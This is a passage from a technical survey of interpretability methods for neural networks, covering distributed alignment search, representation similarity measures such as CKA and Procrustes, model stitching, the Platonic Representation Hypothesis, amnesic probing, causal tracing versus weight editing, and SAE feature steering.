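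In GPT-2, the feed-forward directions had an IIA of at most 4.2% on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues' other reply is that this result is a failure to find anything. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), their own study of the language model Alpaca, reports IIA values around 85% even on unfamiliar inputs.

This is a good reply to the GPT-2 example, since a benchmark based on IIA would have given that direction a very poor score. It doesn't show that high scores are safe. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector that contains it. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$, and let $w$ be the slope of the output with respect to the activations. For small changes, swapping along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by about

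$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

Adding this up over a full set of perpendicular directions gives $w^\top \Delta$, the effect of swapping the whole vector. One direction can exceed that total only if the others push the output back. The largest possible effect comes from the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. If the angle between them is $\theta$, its size relative to the whole is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

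In the three-unit network above, the angle is about 72 degrees, so a single direction can have 2.1 times the effect of the whole vector.

The usual objective for distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it favours directions that change the output more than replacing the entire input does. On a film-review task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input. In six small models, they also examined 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence region where copying the whole activation vector had no significant effect, and DAS produced a significant effect at 4,300 of them.

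The same problem can affect accuracy scores. DAS had significantly higher accuracy than the whole vector at more than half of the places where it also had a significantly larger effect. The median accuracies were 33% for DAS and 16% for the whole vector.

The size of an effect isn't enough to tell whether the network uses a direction, though. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in GPT-2's running total that they consider faithful, based on further experiments on the known circuit, even though it had a larger effect than the whole vector. It reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole vector. The illusory direction in their three-unit network has exactly the same effect as the whole vector.

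### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS can only rotate the activation space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers can align almost any network with almost any algorithm if they allow any invertible map, including nonlinear maps.

A network could memorise every two-digit sum and never compute a carry, but its activations on 17 + 25 would still identify both numbers. A flexible map could work out the carry from those activations and store it in a new coordinate. Changing that coordinate from 1 to 0 and reversing the map could then produce activations like those for 11 + 21, and the network would answer 32. The claim that the network computes a carry would pass the test even though the map did the arithmetic, and powerful probes raise the same worry.

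Sutter and colleagues also found that nonlinear maps removed the differences in score between layers. If every layer passes, the test can no longer be used to find where the variable is represented.

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps, as Muratore and Mathis do for this reason. But a linear map will miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Mueller and colleagues raise that possibility for the carry and invite others to try nonlinear methods on it. Even linear maps can give misleading results. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the network's accuracy on the task, and Tanyel and Ayvaz's oversized effects all come from linear swaps.

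### Controls for a high score

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting each learned direction's effect alongside the effect of copying the whole vector. In the film-review example, a DAS direction at the word "cherished" in layer 10 had 8.5 times the effect of the whole vector. At the word "sweet" in layer 2, the ratio was 0.62, so there was no excess to explain. Because two regions may matter only in combination, they also copy the whole vector at a second region and keep the larger effect. If copying the whole vector still has no effect, success with a learned direction isn't evidence that the network uses that place.

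This comparison works only on tasks where the algorithm predicts the source's own answer. It doesn't work for the carry, where the whole vector should give 77 but the right answer is 32. For cities, it works on questions about the swapped attribute, but not on questions about attributes that should stay the same.

Two controls used in probing, untrained networks and arbitrary labels, also apply to other tests. Arora and colleagues found that distributed alignment search produced causal effects even in untrained models. Both controls matter most for nonlinear maps. The test pairs should also include inputs unlike those in training.

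Muratore and Mathis trained directions for the option's position on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, then changed the letters to digits and tested the directions without retraining. When only the source question used digits, the swap moved the answer to the predicted position in 92 to 96% of pairs. When only the base question used digits, it did so in 45 to 49%, although the model answered 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. The directions therefore represent the position in a form that doesn't depend on the source's labels, but the model must also use something else to answer digit-labelled questions.

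## Comparing the representations of two networks

An interchange intervention tests a claim about one network. To find out whether two networks represent the same inputs alike, or how much further training has changed a network, researchers compute a representation similarity measure. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the same $n$ inputs through both networks and record the activations at one layer of each.
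2. Stack the activations into two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input. A language model produces a vector for every token, so the researcher has to pick one token or average over all of them.
3. Decide which differences to ignore, such as a rotation or the overall scale, and choose a measure that ignores them.
4. Compute the score.
5. Shuffle the rows of $Y$ many times and recompute the score, to see how high it gets by chance.

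### What each measure ignores

Network A from earlier stores two bits in two hidden units. If we triple the second unit's activations, the new hidden layer holds the same information as the old one, but whether the two layers count as similar depends on the measure.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of $X$'s columns and a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The weights can undo any invertible linear map, so the tripled layer scores 1. Two common variants give less influence to minor directions. SVCCA drops the directions with the least variance before running CCA, and PWCCA replaces the plain average of the correlations with a weighted one.

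Orthogonal Procrustes alignment rotates one layer to lie as close as possible to the other. After centring both matrices and scaling each to a Frobenius norm of 1, the researcher computes

$$d(X, Y) = \min_Q \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F = \sqrt{2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_*}$$

$Q$ can be any rotation or reflection, and the nuclear norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Here the nuclear norm is 1 if some $Q$ makes the layers identical. For the tripled layer, the nuclear norm is 0.89 and CKA is 0.78, because stretching a single direction changes both measures.

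Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, measures how similar every pair of inputs is within each network, then correlates the two lists of similarities. It does not match the units of one network to those of the other. If the researcher correlates ranks, changes to the similarities that preserve their order do not affect the result.

Nearest-neighbour overlap uses even less of the geometry. It finds the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in each network, $N_k^X(i)$ and $N_k^Y(i)$, and averages the share they have in common:

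$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_i \left| N_k^X(i) \cap N_k^Y(i) \right|$$

Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared inputs by the number of distinct inputs in the two lists, rather than by the length of one list. If two lists of ten share five inputs, the overlap is 0.5 and the Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that two networks can have the same neighbours for every input and still have a low CKA, because a nonlinear stretch of all distances can lower CKA while preserving their order.

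| Measure | What it compares | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | The best-correlated pairs of directions | Any invertible linear map |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Activations after the best rotation | Rotation, and overall scale if normalised |
| Linear CKA | Dot products between inputs | Rotation and overall scale |
| RSA with ranks | The order of similarities between inputs | Anything that preserves this order |
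| Neighbour overlap | Each input's $k$ nearest neighbours | Anything that preserves these neighbours |

### Six tests of the measures

ReSi, a benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, evaluates measures of representational similarity. It covers 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets. Two of the datasets are text, two are images and three are graphs, such as networks of citations between papers.

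Two of the six tests use predictions. Klabunde and colleagues train ten networks that differ only in their random seed, then check whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy. The second test uses the difference between the networks' outputs on each input instead of accuracy. This is stricter, because two networks that both get 90 of 100 items right can disagree on as many as 20.

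The other four tests use facts about how the researchers built or trained the networks. Three of them compare groups of five networks. In the first, the groups differ in the share of training labels that are random errors. In the second, they differ in how reliably a shortcut added to the training data gives away the label, and in the third, in how much the training inputs were altered (augmentation). Under a good measure, networks from the same group score as more alike than networks from different groups. The sixth test compares layers within one network, where nearby layers should be more alike than distant ones.

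The table gives results for BERT on film-review sentences, and higher is better in every column. The accuracy, output and layer-order columns are rank correlations. The other three are areas under the precision-recall curve for identifying pairs from the same group.

| Measure | Accuracy | Outputs | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
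| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Jaccard | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Concentricity difference | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

No measure does well on every test. PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly, but pairs of networks with higher PWCCA similarity tend to differ more in their outputs. CKA correlates moderately with output differences and not at all with accuracy differences. Ten networks give only 45 pairs, and each network appears in nine of them, so the smaller correlations could easily be due to chance. The group scores also need to be compared with chance. With five networks per group, guessing would score about 0.44 if there were two groups and 0.17 if there were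 five.

The concentricity difference measures how closely each network's activation vectors cluster around their average direction, then subtracts one number from the other, so it is hardly a similarity measure. Yet it is much better than CKA at identifying BERT networks trained on equally noisy labels. Perhaps networks that memorise random labels arrange their inputs in different ways but end up with a similar overall spread. If so, the test's assumption that such networks have similar representations is only partly right, which partly explains CKA's score of 0.59. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what the networks learn.

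Results also change with the network. PWCCA's layer-order score is 1.00 on GraphSAGE, a network for graph data, but 0.11 on ResNet18, an image classifier. CKA scores 0.89 on GraphSAGE and 0.87 on ResNet18. The researchers had to pool and reshape the image networks' activations before comparing layers, which they call suboptimal, and this may partly explain PWCCA's lower score on ResNet18. On the shortcut test, the five main types of measure in the table above (PWCCA, Procrustes, CKA, RSA and Jaccard) all score at least 0.99 on ResNet18, but only 0.32 to 0.64 on BERT.

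How the data is prepared can matter more than which measure is used. ReSi includes a second version of Procrustes that skips the scaling to a norm of 1. Skipping this step raises the score on BERT's random-label test from 0.49 to 0.86, but lowers the correlation on GraphSAGE's output test from 0.63 to −0.18.

Averaged over all tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation, a related measure, for language models, Jaccard similarity for images and neighbour-based measures for graphs. These are reasonable defaults for the final layer of a classifier, which five of the six tests use, but they warrant more caution elsewhere. The largest language model in ReSi has 1.7 billion parameters. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text and images* (2025) compares the representations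 of English sentences and their Italian translations in DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. CKA and neighbour overlap both peaked in the middle layers, but when the researchers joined the vectors of the last 20 tokens, CKA was very high in the early layers and neighbour overlap was not.

ReSi's accuracy test follows *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, in which Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) compared CCA, CKA and Procrustes. They tested whether each measure detects the deletion of important directions from the activations, is unaffected by changes caused only by the random seed, and correlates with differences in accuracy on out-of-distribution data. CCA and CKA often did poorly, while Procrustes did consistently well.

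They suggest that CKA misses moderate differences because it depends on the fourth power of the activations' scale, while squared Procrustes distance depends on the second. For networks A and B, with A's unused unit tripled, the nuclear norm is 0.32, well above the CKA of 0.11 found earlier. In ReSi, which compares more measures on more networks, Procrustes reliably ranks in the better half but is rarely the best.

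CKA has one advantage over Procrustes and PWCCA. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) compared each layer of a network with every layer of a copy trained from a different random start. CKA was always highest for the corresponding layer. Earlier studies had found that the other two measures did not always match corresponding layers.

### Changing the score without changing the function

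As described earlier, moving a single activation can reduce CKA to nearly zero. Suppose $n$ inputs are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, and we move one input's activation farther and farther from the rest. That input eventually accounts for nearly all the variance in the altered layer, and CKA between the original and altered layers approaches about $\sqrt{d}/n$, which is 0.01 for 1,000 inputs and 100 dimensions. If the activation moves away from the boundary between classes, the classifier's prediction stays the same. Neighbour overlap with $k = 10$ would remain about 0.998, because the move affects only that input and the few inputs that had it as a neighbour.

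CKA scores can also be manipulated. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes researchers who modified several layers of a network to produce the CKA scores they wanted, with almost no effect on the network's behavior.

Ordinary training can produce such differences too. If a network's last step multiplies its hidden layer $h$ by a matrix $W$, then replacing $h$ with $Vh$ and $W$ with $WV^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged for any invertible $V$. Shi and colleagues tested whether separate training runs settle on the same $V$, using linear autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input through a hidden layer. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA, however much data they had. With the penalty, runs agreed reliably under CKA from about 4,000 training examples. A low CKA between two networks can therefore reflect the training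 settings. The effect was less extreme in image classifiers, whose neighbour lists agreed in all 96 pairs at the larger data size even without the penalty, which the researchers had not expected.

### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher takes the early layers of the first network and the late layers of the second, freezes both, and trains a small connecting layer between them. If the combined network performs about as well as the second did on its own, the first network's activations contain the information the later layers need. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning. A stitched network's accuracy is easier to interpret because the researcher can compare it with the second network's accuracy.

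The two-bit networks described earlier can be stitched together with a linear connector. A's hidden layer holds both bits, so it can supply the output layer of B or C perfectly. B's hidden layer can supply A's output layer but not C's, which needs the bit that B doesn't store, so stitching B to C gives the right answer only half the time. Stitching results therefore depend on direction, while CKA gives the same score in both directions.

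Stitching and CKA can disagree on trained networks. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) cites Csiszárik and colleagues as showing that a high CKA doesn't guarantee that two networks are functionally similar, and that CKA can fall while functional similarity remains. In the 2022 paper's own experiments, after two networks that label each part of an image learned new classes, CKA showed only a small change in their later layers, but stitching showed a severe loss of function.

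Successful stitching doesn't show that two networks work the same way. The connection from A to C succeeds by relying on a bit that A doesn't use. A powerful connector could also compute something the first network never did, just as a powerful probe can. A linear connector and an untrained first network are therefore useful controls.

### Whether large models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that more capable networks converge on a shared representation of reality, whether they learn from text or images. They ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision models and the captions through language models. The images' nearest neighbours in the vision models overlapped more with the captions' nearest neighbours in the language models when the language model was more capable.

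Larger models can get higher scores without representing inputs more alike. One reason is width. When researchers shuffle the inputs, the average CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p_X\,p_Y}}{n - 1}$$

where $p$ is a layer's effective number of dimensions, which is highest when the variance is spread evenly. For networks A and B this gives $\sqrt{2}/3$, the 0.47 found earlier by shuffling. For two layers with 200 effective dimensions and 1,024 inputs, it is 0.20. The average for neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for $k = 10$, at any width.

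The other reason is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This gives 144 chances of a high score for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both. Its researchers shuffle the inputs in the same way at every layer, find the highest score, and repeat this many times. If $\tau$ is the score that about 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

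$$\max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.375. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

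Shi and colleagues object that the correction can remove a trend. The threshold depends on the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers where the two models' representations are most similar. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 to −0.85 after the correction. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the trend kept its sign in all four model families.

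But their results also give reasons not to rely on any of these trends. In the BLOOMZ family, normalising the activations differently changed the mid-depth trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. Two of the four families had only three model sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

The neighbour evidence also has a problem of scale. With only 1,024 images, an input's nearest neighbours may not be very close to it, and two models can agree on them just by recognising broad categories. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in larger collections. Overlap among the ten nearest neighbours ($k = 10$) fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. In the larger collections, a vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model might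 match its caption with others naming the same make. Among recent models, overlap also levelled off as language ability increased.

Shi and colleagues point out that part of this drop comes from the test getting harder, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer to the input. If $k$ grows in proportion to the collection, overlap stays roughly stable. But when they enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while overlap between copies of one language model trained from different seeds hardly changed. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them.

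Researchers also dispute whether the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the shortest total length of links. Larger models shared more links, even after the correction for width and depth, but the trend weakened when the researchers also required the links to have similar lengths. They take the shared links as evidence of global convergence. However, every such tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links, so the result mostly repeats the evidence for local agreement.

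Whether two networks count as having converged also depends on which differences between their representations are ignored. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis can't be assessed until someone specifies those differences. Allowing any invertible linear map can almost guarantee agreement on a limited sample, while models with different widths and training objectives will generally fail a test that requires all distances to match exactly.

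### From a similarity score to a mechanism

These scores can show that two networks differ, but not which parts of either network produce an output. They are most useful for suggesting where to look. When Kornblith and colleagues made an image classifier eight times deeper, CKA showed that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. They suspected that these layers added little, so they trained a classifier on each layer's activations and found that accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network.

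Comparing individual neurons can identify which ones respond alike in two networks. ReSi includes a measure that pairs each neuron in one network with a highly correlated neuron in the other, then averages the correlations. Koepke and colleagues cite the discovery of "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to similar visual concepts in vision models with different designs and training data. But neurons that respond alike may affect their networks' outputs differently. To test this, a researcher would have to disable each neuron and compare the changes in output.

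The same pairing works for SAE features, with a column for each feature instead of each neuron. Klabunde and colleagues suggest using such comparisons in future tests, and cite work by Lan and colleagues (2024) on features shared across large language models. Many SAE features change with the training seed, so the baseline for comparing models is the share of features that match between two SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds.

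## Checking whether the families agree

In the hand-made network A, a probe could read a bit that never affected the output. Researchers have checked whether this also happens in trained networks by running two kinds of test on the same model and comparing the results.

### Removing a property that a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's activations and measured how well it could still predict words. Their method trains a linear probe for the property, deletes the directions the probe relies on, and then trains a new probe on what is left. Deleting one direction $w$ of length 1 changes an activation vector $h$ to

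$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

The process stops when a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so deleting hundreds of directions would make its predictions worse whatever information they held. As a control, the researchers deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives results for the last layer when BERT's input is the whole sentence, including the word it has to predict. Before any deletion, BERT predicts 94% of words correctly.

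| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing | Directions deleted | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
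| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The two tests agree on the 12 parts of speech. A probe identifies them easily, and deleting them does far more harm than deleting random directions. The errors also fit the loss of part-of-speech information. In a version of the test that hid the word from BERT, the deletion lowered accuracy by 66 points on determiners such as "a" but by only 9 on nouns. Part of speech narrows the choice much more for a hidden determiner, because there are few determiners and thousands of nouns.

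Probing and causal intervention give different results on phrase boundaries. A probe can read them from BERT's last layer, but deleting them there didn't reduce BERT's accuracy. These results are compatible because probing tests what information the layer holds, while deletion tests whether BERT uses it afterwards. Deleting phrase boundaries from some middle layers did reduce accuracy when the word being predicted was hidden, so BERT may use them earlier.

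The intervention gives little evidence about whether BERT needs grammatical relations. Deleting them lowers accuracy by 87 points, but random deletion lowers it by 82, and when the word is hidden, accuracy is 4.67% after either deletion. Elazar and colleagues include these relations among the properties BERT needs, but the control doesn't support that claim.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. But six points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and deletion removed more directions for properties with more labels, so the individual cases are better evidence than the correlation.

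### Properties that training never required

A more direct way to distinguish a property's presence in a network from its use is to train the network on a task where the property can't help. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy did this with natural language inference in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained one network only on sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not distinguish one answer from another. They trained a second network on equally many ordinary pairs, then probed both networks for tense on new sentences.

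In a design that averages a recurrent network's activations over the sentence, the probe scored 82.8% on the past-tense network and 82.9% on the ordinary one. Other designs gave similar pairs of scores, as did the same experiment with singular subjects and singular objects.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the tense scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

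In an artificial task, the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random, so detecting it could not help with the task even indirectly. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this useless information, presumably because they had less capacity.

These networks are older and simpler than current language models, but one clear case is enough to show that a high probe score doesn't mean the network uses the information. Hu and colleagues cite a similar finding from neuroscience. Researchers could read an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success, since a network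 can't use information it doesn't have.

### Checking the removal itself

In amnesic probing, a null result means little if the deletion leaves some of the property behind, and a drop in accuracy means little if the deletion also removes other properties. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both faults in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, using separate probes trained on different sentences from those used to design the intervention.

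Their test sentences resemble "The boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The intervention targets the number of the subject, "boy", and should leave the number of "keys" alone. Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed the subject's number, and selectivity measures how well it preserved the number of "keys". This selectivity is different from the one used with control tasks. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity.

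On BERT's last layer, the deletion method from amnesic probing had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, for a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep uses the same trained probes but pushes each vector to the other side of the probes' boundary, so that a singular subject looks plural. It had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72, for a reliability of 0.83. Nonlinear methods were less reliable than AlterRep in the last three layers and more reliable in the first nine.

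Part of the gap may come from the measure. Let $p$ be the probability that the checking probe gives to "plural". Completeness is $p$ for a change to plural, but for a deletion it is

$$1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

Suppose the probe gives every vector $p = 0.9$ after deletion, whether its subject was singular or plural. The probe's answer then carries no information about the subject, yet completeness is only 0.2. Canby and colleagues recognise a related difficulty, which they see as a problem with deletion in general. The subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so the probe was never trained on vectors that encode neither.

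Changing a property to another realistic value is a better test than deleting it. In these experiments, the more reliable interventions also tended to change BERT's verb choices more. But the evidence comes from one model and one grammatical task with two properties, so AlterRep's advantage may not hold elsewhere.

The network may also rebuild information that researchers delete at earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues deleted information about 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The word was visible to the model in these tests, so later layers could compute its part of speech again.

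### Locating a fact and editing it

Both of the next two tests intervene on the model, and they still disagree. Causal tracing looks for the layers that carry a fact. Researchers add noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of", which lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original activations at a few layers and compute

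$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If the probability recovers to 0.462, the tracing effect is 0.5.

Editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a different answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layer where tracing finds a fact is the best one to edit. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and edited them with ROME, a method that changes one matrix in one feed-forward layer.

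At layer 6, the default layer for ROME, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

Those percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Tracing added most when they matched the edit to the tracing procedure by training the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject.

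Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which layers carry a fact during normal operation, while editing shows where a change can override it. This is plausible because each layer adds to a running total. If layer 17 contributes 3 units towards "Spain", an edit at layer 6 that contributes 5 towards "Sweden" can change the model's answer without altering layer 17. Tracing can therefore locate a fact correctly and still be a poor way to choose which layer to edit.

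*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) replies directly to Hase and colleagues, arguing that their result depends on how researchers locate the fact and how they judge the edit. Tracing effects on the output tends to find components that put a known fact into the requested form. If researchers edit those components, a differently formatted question may still bring out the old fact, and a little retraining can restore it. Edits to the components that first retrieve the fact were more robust. Because the paper changed both the locating method and the standard of success, it limits Hase and colleagues' conclusion but does not contradict their measurements.

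A successful edit doesn't confirm where a behavior is located either. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined 16 attention heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness. With a simple steering rule, editing these heads seemed to work far better than editing 16 random ones. When the researchers searched for the best possible edit to each set, the random heads often did just as well. The truthfulness heads had stood out in the first comparison because the steering rule was weak.

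Locations found by causal tests can still help limit how much of a model is edited. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) corrected failures in AI agents by fine-tuning either the layers that causal tests had picked out or the whole model. On a Qwen model, the restricted version trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. It did worse on a measure of remaining failures (0.225 against 0.205, where lower is better) but preserved more of the model's existing behaviour. Results varied across five model families. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen layers would show how much of the benefit comes from the location and how much from changing less of the model.

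### What a feature detects and what it produces

Descriptions of SAE features usually come from the text that activates them, but amplifying a feature may produce different text. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature an input score for what activates it and an output score for what it produces. They multiplied the feature's direction by the model's final matrix and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that appear in this list.

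For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience,". They take the listed token that the model ranks highest and compute

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The score is the increase over the value without amplification.

One feature in layer 8 responds to "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair.

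Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models, and few scored highly on both measures. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the network and output scores in the last third. Features in between scored low on both, but they may still have a function. A feature for an abstract property, such as sarcasm, may have no characteristic tokens to put in the list.

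Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a steered text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. That test is partly circular, because it counts the same tokens that the output score uses to choose features. AxBench is a fairer test, since a judge model rates the steered text.

On AxBench, filtering raised the steering score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement claimed in the paper is relative to AxBench's published SAE scores, 0.191 and 0.140. At layer 31, about three quarters of that gain was present before filtering, so it must come from other differences in the set-up. Dropping weak features presumably also drops the AxBench concepts that came from them, while the other methods' scores cover every concept. Prompting still scored higher, at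 about 1.07 at both layers.

The distinction between the two roles still holds despite these objections, but activations help somewhat in finding features that steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest activation-based scores is not the best strategy, but that features close to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well. An SAE may have split one concept among several features, so a method that picks only one of them could miss part of the concept.

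### When two tests agree

Agreement between two tests is more convincing when the second could easily have failed. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in Pythia-1B, from experiments that AI agents designed and ran. In the prompt, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although it is in New Jersey. Some questions are about where the final is, and others are about what James believes.

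The agents first ranked attention heads by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to small changes in the weights. They then set the output of the top heads to zero.

| Heads set to zero | Questions about James's belief | Questions about the fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| One head in layer 4 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

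The ranking and the intervention agree, because each set of heads mainly affects the questions it ranked highly for. Removing the layer 4 head also barely changed the model's predictions on ordinary text. The two tests are not fully independent, since both measure how the output depends on the heads. The third row has a simpler explanation than a loss of reasoning about facts. Those three heads may help the model give the facts it has learned when the text contradicts them. A model that always repeated the stated belief would get every question about James right and every question about the fact wrong.

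Two benchmarks described earlier also show partial agreement, between probes and interventions in the corrected CausalGym and between similarity scores and outputs in ReSi.

### Choosing the second test

The most useful second test is the one most likely to fail if the first result is misleading. After a successful probe, for example, an intervention is useful because it could fail if the network never used the information the probe found. A second probe of the same kind would still succeed in that case, so it adds little.

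If the second test disagrees, its control needs checking before the first result is rejected. An intervention that does no more damage than a random one is inconclusive, as happened with grammatical relations in BERT. If the control is sound, the next question is whether the two tests measured the same thing at the same layer. Often both results hold, and only the broader claim has to be dropped.

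| First result | What may be wrong | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| A description predicts when a unit fires | The unit has no effect, or a different one | Amplify the unit on neutral text and see which words become more likely |
| A probe reads a property | The network doesn't use it | Change the property to another realistic value, and make an equally large random change |
| A probe fails | The property is present in another form | Try a more flexible probe with a control task, and more training data |
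| An intervention changes the output | It damaged something else | Probe for other properties afterwards, and test unrelated behaviours |
| An intervention has no effect | Some of the property remains, or later layers rebuild it | Probe for the property at that layer and at later ones |
| An edit at a chosen place works | It would work anywhere | Search equally hard for an edit at random places |
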